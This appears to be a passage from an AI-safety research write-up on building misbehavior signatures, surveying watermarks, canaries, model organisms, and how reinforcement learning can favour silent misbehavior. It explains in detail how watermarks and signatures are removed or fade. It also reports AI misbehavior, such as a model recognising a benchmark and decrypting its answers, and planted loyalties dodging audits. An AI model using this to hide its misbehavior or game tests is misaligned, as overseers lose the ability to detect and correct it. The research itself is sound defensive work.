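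Attacks that change only the prompt can also reduce a model's ability. To measure this loss, *The Jailbreak Tax* uses harmless questions with known answers and makes models refuse them. It either instructs or fine-tunes a model to refuse all questions about biology or math, or rewords math problems so that they seem dangerous, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. The rewording might itself confuse a model, so the researchers also wrote versions about odd but harmless things, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

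Tests of eight types of attack gave very different results. Attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt reduced accuracy on math by up to 92%. Filling the prompt with many examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions barely reduced it, although both approaches often got past the refusals. Disagreement among earlier studies fits this pattern. StrongREJECT found that attack prompts lowered scores on MMLU, while AgentHarm found little loss on tasks with tools but tested only one attack.

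The best attacks recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so refusal training had evidently left the model's ability intact. A poor answer after an attack may therefore come from a clumsy prompt, and a better prompt could produce a good one.

### Who notices the loss

When someone downloads a self-destructing model and tries to retrain it, the damage happens on that person's computer. The developer gets no alert and may never learn of the attempt. Removing some watermarks also reduces a model's accuracy, but the owner can still look for the mark in a suspicious model. With a self-destructing model, only the attacker sees the signature. If the model collapses, the attacker learns that one set of training choices failed and can try another on the original file.

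For downloaded models, the loss of ability is mainly a deterrent. Its value depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and which other models are available. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download, and the same applies to a model that self-destructs. The developer also cannot strengthen the defense after release, when new attacks appear.

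A company that hosts the model and fine-tunes it for customers is in a better position, because it can run a benchmark before and after each job, or search the new model's answers for the repeated "error" that CTRAP produces. An unusual fall in the benchmark score would be a reason to examine the customer's data. The company doesn't need to know in advance which kind of harm to look for, and the check could also warn an honest customer whose data contains harmful material by accident.

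The company would first have to learn how much scores vary after harmless fine-tuning jobs, since harmless training on a narrow task can also lower general ability. It would also miss many attempts at harmful fine-tuning. The SEAM model kept its benchmark score after training on a dataset with 20% harmful examples, and a customer who wants to avoid attention has a reason to mix harmful examples with harmless ones. To catch these attempts, the company would have to inspect the training data or test the finished model with harmful requests.

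## What watermarks show about signals that resist removal

The owner of a watermark can still read it after the text or model is out of the owner's control, whereas only the attacker sees a self-destructing model collapse. People who cheat on essays, spread propaganda or copy models without permission have reasons to remove watermarks, so researchers have studied removal in detail. Their results help show what would make a misbehavior signature hard to remove.

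### Counting favored tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that many text watermarks build on. Before the model writes each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into favored tokens and the rest. The program then adds a fixed amount to the score of every favored token. For example, adding 2 raises the favored tokens' combined probability from 50% to about 88%. When one token is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the addition makes little difference, so the text still reads normally.

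Anyone with the key can recreate the division for each token and count the favored ones, without running the model. People who write without the key use favored tokens only by chance. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γ × T) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of favored tokens among them, and γ is the favored share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is favored, a 200-token text should contain about 100 favored tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 favored tokens has a z-score of 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag text as watermarked when its z-score exceeds 4, which happens with unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000.

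In tests with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, watermarked 200-token passages contained 159.5 favored tokens on average, and 98.4% of the passages were detected. Most of those that went undetected, such as memorized text, had few plausible choices for each token. Because the evidence is spread over the whole passage, light editing does not remove the watermark. In a stricter version that uses only favored tokens, an editor who knew the key and changed 200 tokens out of 1,000 would still leave a z-score of about 6.3.

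### Marking only some of the output

A high z-score shows that the model probably wrote the text, but a cake recipe and a bomb recipe get the same watermark. For a misbehavior signature, something would have to apply the bias only when the model misbehaves. A program outside the model could do this only if it could already detect misbehavior. The alternative is to train the model to apply the bias itself under certain conditions.

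Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, did this with French as the condition. They wanted model owners to be able to recognize their model behind someone else's service by sending it French prompts. The training minimizes:

loss = L(mark) on French text + λ × L(preserve) on other text

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that pulls the model's token probabilities on French text toward those of the original model with the watermark added. The second penalizes the model if, on other text, it makes any token more likely than the original model did. The researchers trained three models this way, with 1 to 8 billion weights. The test found the watermark in every trained model and in none of the originals, and average benchmark scores changed by at most one point. The watermark also survived all 25 ordinary changes they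 tried, including fine-tuning.

The watermark survived partly because the test pools the answers to as many as 1,000 prompts. Suppose fine-tuning weakens a watermark until only 52% of tokens are favored. A single 200-token answer then has a z-score of about 0.6, which could easily be chance, but 50 such answers pooled together have a z-score of 4.

Misbehavior is a harder condition for a watermark than French text. An owner can ask the model for more French, but a developer cannot request more examples of a rare act of sabotage, and pooling those examples with harmless output dilutes the mark. Harmful actions may also be short and leave little choice of wording, as in a command that books a flight. The model must also recognize that it is misbehaving, and the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark tests with a section sign recognized exam questions far better than agentic tasks.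 A conditional watermark would therefore suit long harmful texts better than harmful actions.

Gloaguen and colleagues also trained models in which a special token turns on the watermark for the text that follows. If a misbehavior marker worked this way, the text after it would still carry the watermark even if someone deleted the marker.

### Entangled watermarks

Other watermarks identify a stolen model by its behavior. A thief can copy a classifier without seeing its weights by sending it many inputs and training a new model on its answers. To recognize such copies, the owner of an image classifier might train it to give a certain wrong label to any picture with a small white square in the corner. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, found that pictures with the square activated fewer neurons than ordinary pictures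 did, and different ones. A thief who sends only ordinary pictures copies how the classifier labels those pictures but does not copy the watermark.

Their remedy makes the network represent both kinds of picture in the same way. They measure the overlap with the *soft nearest neighbor loss*, which asks how much of an example's neighborhood belongs to its own group:

S = −average over i of log [ (sum over j in i's group of exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² ÷ T)) ÷ (sum over all k of exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² ÷ T)) ]

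Here xᵢ is the activation vector of example i at one layer, and both sums exclude i. One group contains watermark pictures, and the other contains ordinary pictures with the label the owner chose for the watermark. The temperature T sets how quickly a neighbor's influence fades with distance.

Suppose T is 1 and an example has two neighbors, one from its own group at a squared distance of 1 and one from the other group at a squared distance of 9. The fraction in brackets is then 0.9997 and the example contributes almost nothing to S. If the other group's neighbor moves to a squared distance of 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.69. A high S therefore means that the groups overlap, so the training rewards it:

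total loss = classification error − κ × sum of S over the layers

The number κ sets how much weight the overlap gets. The table shows how often copied models assigned the owner's chosen label to watermark examples, minus the rate for models without a watermark.

| Task | Ordinary watermark, in copies | Entangled watermark, in copies | Accuracy lost by the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 66% | 0.1 points |
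| Clothing | 9% | 58% | 0.2 points |
| Spoken words | 4% | 42% | 0.6 points |
| Clothing, deeper network | 6% | 25% | 3.3 points |
| Objects, 10 labels | 8% | 19% | 0.4 points |
| Objects, 100 labels | 8% | 22% | 0.3 points |

Jia and colleagues calculated that even the lowest rate among the entangled watermarks lets an owner prove the theft with 95% confidence in under 100 queries. They also tried to remove the watermark by deleting the neurons that a copy used least, but the watermark rate fell below 20% only after the copy had lost more than 40 points of accuracy.

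The protection depends on secrecy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who knows the trigger and the settings can remove the watermark completely. In one test on the clothing images, a thief who knew everything except which two labels the watermark connected reduced the rate from 49% to 23% with a wrong guess and to 6% with a correct one.

*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later put entangled watermarks through a harsher test, copying a watermarked classifier trained on the 10-label object images. As with trapdoors, removal was much easier for an attacker who prepared for the defense. An unprepared thief's copy kept the watermark 40% of the time, but a thief who expected some kind of watermark got the rate down to 2%, with only about one point less accuracy. On pictures of 200 bird species, the worst-case rate was 1.6%, and proving ownership would take about 151,000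 queries. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and demanded stronger proof than Jia and colleagues did, but the drop from 40% to 2% does not depend on that standard.

Entanglement also creates a problem specific to misbehavior signatures, because the more a signature shares with ordinary competence, the more likely it is to appear during ordinary work. In Jia and colleagues' design, earlier layers represent watermarked and ordinary examples alike, and later layers separate them. A misbehavior signature would need a similar separation to keep false alarms low, and an attacker could target the layers that perform it.

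The choice of layer matters in larger models too. Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, hid a 32-bit message in the activations of CLIP, a widely used image model, and then fine-tuned the model to outline objects. With the message at layer 12, they recovered at least 28 of the 32 bits 98% of the time. At layer 14 the rate was 61%, and at the first and last layers the method never worked. Unusually large activations begin at layer 12, and they suspect the message lasts because later layers depend heavily on those activations.

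### Why rewriting defeats strong watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that some watermarks cannot resist a determined attacker, even one who knows neither the key nor the method. Their theorem concerns *strong* watermarks, which are meant to be impossible to remove with realistic computing power without making the output noticeably worse. A *weak* watermark has to survive only specified changes, such as a limited number of edits.

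The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an answer is at least as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that a long series of these changes can reach the whole range of good answers. The attacker's final answer need not mean the same as the original. For example, a student who wants to hide the source of an essay can use any essay that would get the same grade.

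An attacker can make random changes to a watermarked answer and keep only those that preserve its quality. After enough changes, the answer no longer depends on the original, so it is unrelated to the watermark key. The detector then flags it at about its false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the attacker succeeds about 99% of the time. The owner cannot prevent this by marking most of the good answers, because the detector would then flag essays that people wrote themselves.

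The theorem does not apply when there is only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, but nobody can watermark such an answer either. Zhang and colleagues expect the attacker's position to improve as models do. A capable model could obey a request for an essay that meets an arbitrary condition so strict that only one good essay satisfies it, which would leave no choices to carry a mark.

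The attack also lowered the average z-scores of three text watermarks from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below the usual 5% significance threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1, a strong preference for the original, to +1, a strong preference for the altered text. Among texts from which the attack had removed the watermark, the average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, so it reduced their quality only slightly.

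### Which assumptions apply to misbehavior

The argument applies to a signature in text that has left the developer's control. Someone who gets propaganda from a model can rewrite it until the signature is gone, and a single marker word is even easier to remove than a watermark. But if the developer checks each answer before delivering it, the user has had no chance to rewrite it.

The assumption about judging quality is less likely to hold for harmful requests. A user who needs a model's help with a dangerous procedure may be unable to tell whether a changed version would still work, and automated judges often mistake useless honeypot answers for usable ones. For actions, the assumption about small changes is also less likely to hold, because an agent cannot revise an email it has already sent. But it could still choose beforehand among many ways to do the same damage.

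The last step of the proof applies least well to misbehavior signatures. It requires the mark to be rare among good answers when the key is chosen at random. A misbehavior signature has to be rare among harmless outputs, but it should be present in nearly all harmful ones. If every way of achieving the harmful result also produced the signature, a search among successful harmful outputs would never find one without it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a signature that misbehavior cannot occur without. It is a problem for signatures that training merely adds to the text, because the harm doesn't depend on them.

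Activation watermarking is a mixed case. Its key is random, but an outsider can only change the prompt and hope that the activations move.

The random walk also resembles reinforcement learning, which tries variations and keeps those that score well. If the score measures only success at a task, the model can drift away from the signature during training even though nothing penalizes it. This would fit the puzzle experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which the frequency of a model's acknowledgments of failure became unpredictable when training neither rewarded nor penalized them.

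### A proof that removal can be hard

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) reports an apparently opposite result for models that anyone can download. Users of such a model can switch off any program that adjusts its token scores, so the watermark has to be in the weights. Each token has a bias, a constant that raises or lowers its score in every context, and Christ and colleagues add a small random number to each bias. The list of these random numbers is the key. To detect the watermark in a text, the owner adds up the numbers for each different token in it.

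The proof relies on the same geometry as activation watermarking. With a vocabulary of n tokens, the key is a direction in n dimensions. If an attacker changes the biases without knowing the key, only about 1/√n of the change's length counts toward removing the mark, or about 1/224 for 50,000 tokens. The attacker must therefore change the biases by much more than the owner did, which ruins the text. In tests on two models from Meta's OPT family, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100.

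The two theorems are compatible because they assume different attackers. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can recognize good text and revises each answer separately. Christ and colleagues' attacker wants an altered model that writes good unmarked text by itself, but knows little about the original model beyond what it can learn from the marked one. In the proof for text, this attacker also changes only the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that their result should extend to other changes, but leave a formal treatment to future work.

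### Open-weight watermarks after fine-tuning

Most people who modify a downloaded model are not trying to remove a watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether watermarks in Llama-2-7B survive such ordinary changes. The tests covered Christ and colleagues' biases; distillation, which trains a model to imitate its own watermarked output; and GaussMark, which adds random noise to a selected set of weights. The table gives the share of 100 news passages that the detector recognized at a false-positive rate of 5%.

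| Change to the model | Distillation | GaussMark | Token biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Storing weights at 4-bit precision | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on math, 500 steps | 75% | 69% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on math, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
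| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Compression hardly affected the watermarks because it is designed to preserve what the model does. Fine-tuning all the weights on web text nearly erased them, without making the model's output less fluent by the researchers' measure. The watermark backed by a proof did no better than the others, because fine-tuning changes far more than the biases. Gloaguen and colleagues add that the leading open models have no such biases, so the watermark needs an extra component that a user could simply disable.

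The marks also faded faster on the subject of the fine-tuning than on other subjects. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B, at a false-positive rate of 1%, in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026). Fine-tuning on math or German lowered detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the same subject and to 28–40% on others. This is a problem for a misbehavior signature, because harmful fine-tuning trains the model on the behavior the signature is supposed to mark.

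Scharff and colleagues made watermarks more durable against merging, the practice of combining the weights of several models into one. At each training step, they form a temporary mixture:

mixed weights = α × weights in training + (1 − α) × original weights

They pick α at random between 0.1 and 1, then adjust the weights in training so that the mixture carries the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before merging, detection was about the same as for an ordinary distilled watermark. Simulating an attack during training helped against that attack, as it did for some self-destructing models. Fine-tuning still removed most of the watermark.

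Newer designs slow the loss of the watermark. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters the final layer, which converts activations into token scores, so that the meaning of the preceding text influences which tokens the model favors. This helps the watermark survive paraphrasing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector detected 91% of paraphrased passages from Llama-2-7B, compared with 55% to 72% for three other open-weight methods. After the model was fine-tuned on instructions, the detector still detected all news passages but only 70% of answers to instructions.

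*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports 17% detection after 1,500 steps of math fine-tuning, compared with at most 8% for the other methods it tested. *MarkTune* (2025), which trains a model to strengthen GaussMark's signal while preserving text quality, reports that its watermarks are very robust to attacks on open weights. As with self-destructing models, outside tests may be less favorable than the designers' own.

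### Design lessons for signatures

A secret key protects a signature only if attackers cannot work out the key from what they have. Bakshi and colleagues note that people can reverse-engineer a watermark that always favors the same tokens, and OpenStamp varies which tokens it favors partly for this reason. OpenStamp's detector compares the marked model with the original, so the original weights must also stay private. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose unmarked version is already public. A developer could keep the original weights private by adding a misbehavior signature before the first release and never publishing the earlier weights.

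Training can add redundancy to a watermark, as longer texts do. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a watermark into a small GPT-2 model using either the usual 40 million tokens or about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of math fine-tuning, detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 48% with the smaller amount, 81% with the larger, and 91% when the model had learned from watermarked text since the start of pretraining. The gain was smaller on web text, from 47% to 57–63%. Training a misbehavior signature as thoroughly would require very many varied marked examples, which again risks teaching the misbehavior itself.

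The hardest marks to remove rely on the same parts of the model as something the attacker wants to keep. SEAM, which is based on coupled gradients, applies the same idea to harmful fine-tuning. Bakshi and colleagues tested how much a model depends on OpenStamp's marked layer by resetting the layer and retraining it. Even after 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity (lower is better) was 352, compared with 15 for the intact model.

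But ordinary fine-tuning weakens the same watermark without destroying the layer, because fluent text depends on the layer as a whole, not on the small offset that carries the mark. Fine-tuning could weaken a misbehavior signature in the same way, since a model can usually do harm just as well without producing the signature. Routine updates might then gradually erase it even if nobody tried to remove it, and the developer would see only that the alarms had stopped.

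## What canaries show about testing whether a signature still works

If alarms stop, a developer cannot tell whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has only lost its signature. One way to find out is to cause misbehavior deliberately and see whether the signature appears. Researchers already use planted items, called *canaries*, to check what training has done to a model.

### Planted secrets and exposure

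Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used canaries to measure how much private detail a language model memorizes. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training text, with nine digits drawn at random. After training, they ranked all the possible nine-digit versions of the sentence by how probable the model found them. The canary's *exposure* is:

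exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Nine digits give a billion candidates. In one small model the canary ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. A model that hasn't memorized the canary may still assign some numbers higher probability than others, but because the digits are random, the canary is equally likely to have any rank, and the chance of a false result can be calculated exactly.

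| Rank among a billion | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Exposure can reveal memorization too weak to show in the model's output. The top-ranked canary began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so an ordinary user would probably not have seen the number. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Planting canaries up to 10,000 times among a billion training sequences did not affect the tool's accuracy, and exposure reached only about 10.

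A developer could measure a marker token similarly by choosing it at random from 1,024 unused tokens and ranking its probability against the others during misbehavior. The maximum exposure would be 10 bits, and a drop in exposure could show that the link between misbehavior and the marker was weakening before the marker stopped appearing. The developer would have to repeat the measurement on harmless text, since training may have made the marker more likely everywhere.

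### Canary strings in benchmarks

Benchmark makers use canaries to keep test questions out of training data. BIG-bench, a collection of tasks from 2022, contains a unique string of characters so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on some of those documents. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models among those that can.

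*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concluded from this that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But blog posts about evaluation also contain the string. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied to the later post that Google filters out documents containing the benchmark questions but doesn't filter on the string. Gemini could therefore have learned the string without seeing the questions. A canary is ambiguous if something other than the event it is meant to detect can produce it.

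*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, has a similar problem. Its public repository and its unpublished questions carry the same token, so a model that reproduces the token may have seen either. Separate tokens would have made it possible to distinguish a leak of the questions from ordinary web scraping. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that many benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have no canary.

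An accidental oddity in a benchmark can serve the same purpose as a planted string. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four models keep writing after they answered a benchmark question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their reference solutions. It also copied the misspelling "examble", which it is unlikely to have produced independently.

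Matches on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, are much weaker evidence. All four models, including two that showed little leakage elsewhere, reproduced 12% to 15% of its questions. WinoGrande's questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model given one may be able to write the other without having trained on it.

### When an obvious canary misleads

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to recognize copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried this with books used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They inserted a computer-generated passage into each book many times, then tested whether these passages were more predictable to the model than similar ones left out of the training data. The test could not detect passages repeated 100 times. It distinguished 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times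 from the left-out ones with an AUROC of 0.75. An author who had used 100 repetitions and found nothing might have wrongly concluded that the model was not trained on the book.

Developers routinely delete repeated passages from training data, which would also remove these traps. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, therefore varied the copies. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books that each contained ten versions of a 100-token passage. With four tokens replaced in each version, the AUROC for detecting the passage was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten identical copies and 0.59 for a single copy. The replacements were evenly spaced, so the versions shared no long identical stretches for a typical deletion program to find.

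Making a canary stranger does not always make it work better. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on movie reviews containing canaries and had it write new reviews, as a company might do to share data without revealing its customers' text. They looked for traces of the canaries in both the model and the new reviews.

| Canary | AUROC from the model | AUROC from the new reviews |
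|---|---|---|
| Unusual generated text | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary reviews | 0.911 | 0.74 |

The model memorized the unusual text almost perfectly but rarely drew on it when writing normal reviews. With even stranger canaries, detection from the new reviews fell to about chance. An auditor who chose the canaries that were easiest to find in the model would have underestimated how much the new reviews revealed.

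In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) recommend a compromise in which a language model writes canaries in the style of the private data, with its randomness turned up so that the text is unusual but still coherent. They plant 3,000 of these canaries and hold back another 3,000 as controls. They also advise planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, because a separate test run may turn out differently.

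In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a more serious way for a canary to give a misleading result. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. Some examples contained an invented customer name and a four-digit code, which the model had to include in its answer. In one version the customer's message showed the code, and in the other it had the word "redacted" instead. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.29.

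The researchers then hid the code in both versions and measured how well the model remembered it. After 16 appearances in training, the median exposure of the redacted codes had reached the maximum. The median for visible codes was still below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the visible code from the message, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it copied that one every time. A test that left the code visible would have shown perfect recall even though the model had not memorized the code.

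### Planting misbehavior to test a signature

A signature test can start by turning a copy of the model into a model organism with a known kind of misbehavior. Suppose the signature appears in all 300 independent trials. If the true miss rate were m, the probability of this result would be:

P(no misses in 300 trials) = (1 − m)³⁰⁰

If the miss rate m were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make that result less likely, so a developer who sees no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

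The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If they consist of ten scenarios with 30 slightly different wordings each, and the signature either works or fails for a whole scenario, there are in effect only ten trials. Ten successes out of ten rule out only miss rates above about 26%. Canaries planted in the same training run can also affect each other. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a median exposure of 3.36 for canaries that appeared four times each. When the training data also included canaries that appeared more often, the median for those that appeared four times rose to the maximum. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries that interfere with each other as little as possible. A developer testing several kinds of misbehavior could plant each in a separate copy of the model.

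The 1% limit also applies only to misbehavior like the planted examples. The easiest way to make a model misbehave is to tell it to, but then the prompt contains the instruction, just as the bank messages contained the visible codes. The model may produce the signature because it has read an order to sabotage a task, without recognizing sabotage in its own actions. The signature could then appear in all 300 trials but never when the model sabotages a task for its own reasons.

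A developer can check for this by testing the instruction and the act separately. In one condition, the prompt tells the model to sabotage the task, but the available tools make sabotage impossible. In the other, a model organism sabotages the task without being instructed to. A signature that tracks the act should appear only in the second condition, while one that tracks intentions may appear in both. The reporting agents described earlier did generalize from instructed to uninstructed misbehavior, so the problem is not inevitable, but developers need to test each signature separately.

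Researchers can also make model organisms that are hard to detect. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes models with a planted loyalty. Testing the models' outputs seldom revealed it, but monitoring the training data did. Detecting a signature in such a model is a harder test than detecting one in a model that is openly rude. But a goal that researchers planted with fine-tuning may differ internally from one that developed during months of reinforcement learning.

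Planting misbehavior in a model can damage the signature, because fine-tuning often weakens the link between the two. If the signature fails in a model organism, the developer should fine-tune another copy for equally long on harmless data and check whether the signature still catches misbehavior it caught before. If it fails there too, the cause is probably fine-tuning in general. Mitchell and colleagues advise planting canaries in the final model, but that advice can't be applied directly to misbehavior because nobody would release a model with planted sabotage. Instead, the test copy has to go through the same later training as the real model.

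The developer should also leave entire types of misbehavior out of signature training. If the model was trained to produce the signature with dishonest bookings and leaked emails, the developer could test whether the signature also appears when the model sabotages code. If the developer then uses a failed test to improve the signature, that test becomes training data, and the next test needs a new type of misbehavior. Success on several unfamiliar types is better evidence than more trials of a familiar one, though it cannot cover misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

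The model should not be able to recognize the test, because if it can, it might behave well or show the signature only when someone is checking. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports. Developers can base planted tests on real tasks and keep descriptions of the tests out of later training data. A canary string in those descriptions would make them easier to filter out.

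### Testing after each training stage

Memorization can fade after a canary's last appearance. Carlini and colleagues saw exposure jump each time training reached the canary and then decline until the next time. The effect of timing is also hard to predict. In the banking experiment, eight appearances early in training gave a median exposure of 3.68, and eight late ones gave 13.29. When the learning rate fell during training, as it often does in practice, the order reversed, to 8.76 for early appearances and 1.32 for late ones.

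A signature that works right after its own training may therefore behave quite differently in the finished model. If the developer repeats the planted tests after every later stage, they can tell which stage caused a failure. Thirty independent trials are enough to notice a large loss, because a signature that had fallen to 90% reliability would have only about a 4% chance of producing no misses. Confirming that reliability is still above 99% takes the full 300 trials.

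### A harmless trait as a warning of change

Planted misbehavior requires a separate copy of the model, but a developer could plant a harmless trait in the real one. *Concept Poisoning* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues) suggests subtly changing science fiction stories in the training data so that people who deal with friendly AIs wear green shirts and evil robots drive blue cars. During later training, the developer would regularly ask the model its favorite color. If the answer changed from green to blue for no apparent reason, the developer would have reason to investigate. A deceptive model would know to lie about being misaligned, but it might not realize that its favorite color also revealed its misalignment.

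The researchers also tested the idea on simpler concepts. They first trained GPT-4.1-mini to be rude whenever a message began with a trigger word. They then trained it to start its answer with "TT" when the user gave it a rude passage to work on. This second stage never included the trigger or a rude answer from the model, but the model still gave "TT" a higher probability when the trigger was about to make it rude. That probability predicted rude answers with an AUROC of 0.787. It did not rise in a control model that had learned to link "TT" with excessive enthusiasm. This is a small example of a signature carrying over from text the model reads to its own behavior.

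A second experiment linked the word "elm" to ordinary use and "esk" to evaluations. Using the difference between the two words' probabilities, the researchers classified about 65% of prompts correctly. But GPT-4.1 already gave "esk" a higher probability on some exam questions, and when the researchers swapped the words, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Drawing the words at random from a large set, as Carlini and colleagues did with digits, would have shown how much of the result came from the model's existing bias toward certain words.

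Betley and colleagues have since stopped this work. Their results outside toy examples were weak, and the training changes the model, so the trait may not reveal what the original model believed. They also lacked a good deceptive model to test the method on.

The disappearance of a planted trait would be even harder to interpret. A habit without a clear trigger, such as saying "Thanks for the question," which Feng and colleagues taught a model, can vanish during unrelated training, which would cause many false alarms. A habit with a clear trigger is more stable, but it might also survive harmful changes. To be useful, the trait would have to change with the disposition the developer cares about and stay the same during ordinary updates.

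*CANARY* (2026) comes closer to this without planting anything. It monitors features that already exist in a model's activations, and it detected harmful fine-tuning perfectly even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. A method based on the model's written output detected nothing when the harmful share was below 7.5%. Fine-tuning on harmless personas or random tokens left the score near chance, so the features respond to harmful content and not to every change in the model. But the test prompts came from the same domain as the fine-tuning, so a developer would still need to plant other kinds of harmful change to learn what the method misses.

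## What happens when training rewards hiding the signature

Later training can weaken a signature even when the score doesn't depend on it. If misbehavior scores higher without the signature, reinforcement learning directly trains the model to misbehave without it. This can happen because a developer penalizes the signature on purpose, or because a grader happens to give higher scores to answers without it.

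### A simple model of selection

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly a small advantage adds up. Divide a model's misbehavior into two variants, signaled and silent. Assume that each training update multiplies a variant's share by the exponential of its reward, then rescales both shares so that they add up to 1. If silent misbehavior earns d more than signaled misbehavior, then after t updates:

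silent ÷ signaled = (silent ÷ signaled at the start) × exp(d × t)

If d is 0.1, silent misbehavior grows from 1% to half of all misbehavior in ln(99) ÷ 0.1 updates, or about 46. If it starts at one in a million, which is 10,000 times rarer, it takes about 138 updates, only three times as many.

Penalizing the signature can seem to work at first and then fail. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.9 and misbehavior earns 1, but the penalty lowers the reward to 0.7 when the misbehavior comes with the signature.

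| Updates | Honest work | Signaled misbehavior | Silent misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 90.1% | 0.03% | 9.8% |
| 60 | 55.3% | almost 0 | 44.7% |
| 80 | 14.4% | almost 0 | 85.6% |

After 20 updates, misbehavior has fallen from 50% to about 3%, so a developer who stopped there would have a better model. By 80 updates, the alarms have stopped, but the model misbehaves more than it did at the start.

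Silence may also lower the score on the task. If it avoids a penalty of 0.1 but lowers the score by 0.15, then d is −0.05, and silent misbehavior shrinks from 10% to 1% of all misbehavior in about 48 updates. In this model, the coupling holds whenever losing the signature reduces reward by more than the penalty it avoids.

The exponential rule is only an approximation. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar equations for how a language model's responses compete during reinforcement learning. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, uses a different rule. Under that rule, each variant has a score that determines its probability, and an update changes the score by that probability times the gap between the variant's reward and the average reward, so the scores of rare variants change slowly. The table applies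 both rules to signaled and silent misbehavior, with d at 0.1 and a learning rate of 1.

| Silent share at the start | Updates to reach half, exponential rule | Updates to reach half, Geodesic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 1% | 46 | 541 |
| 0.01% | 92 | about 50,000 |
| 0.0001% | 138 | about 5 million |

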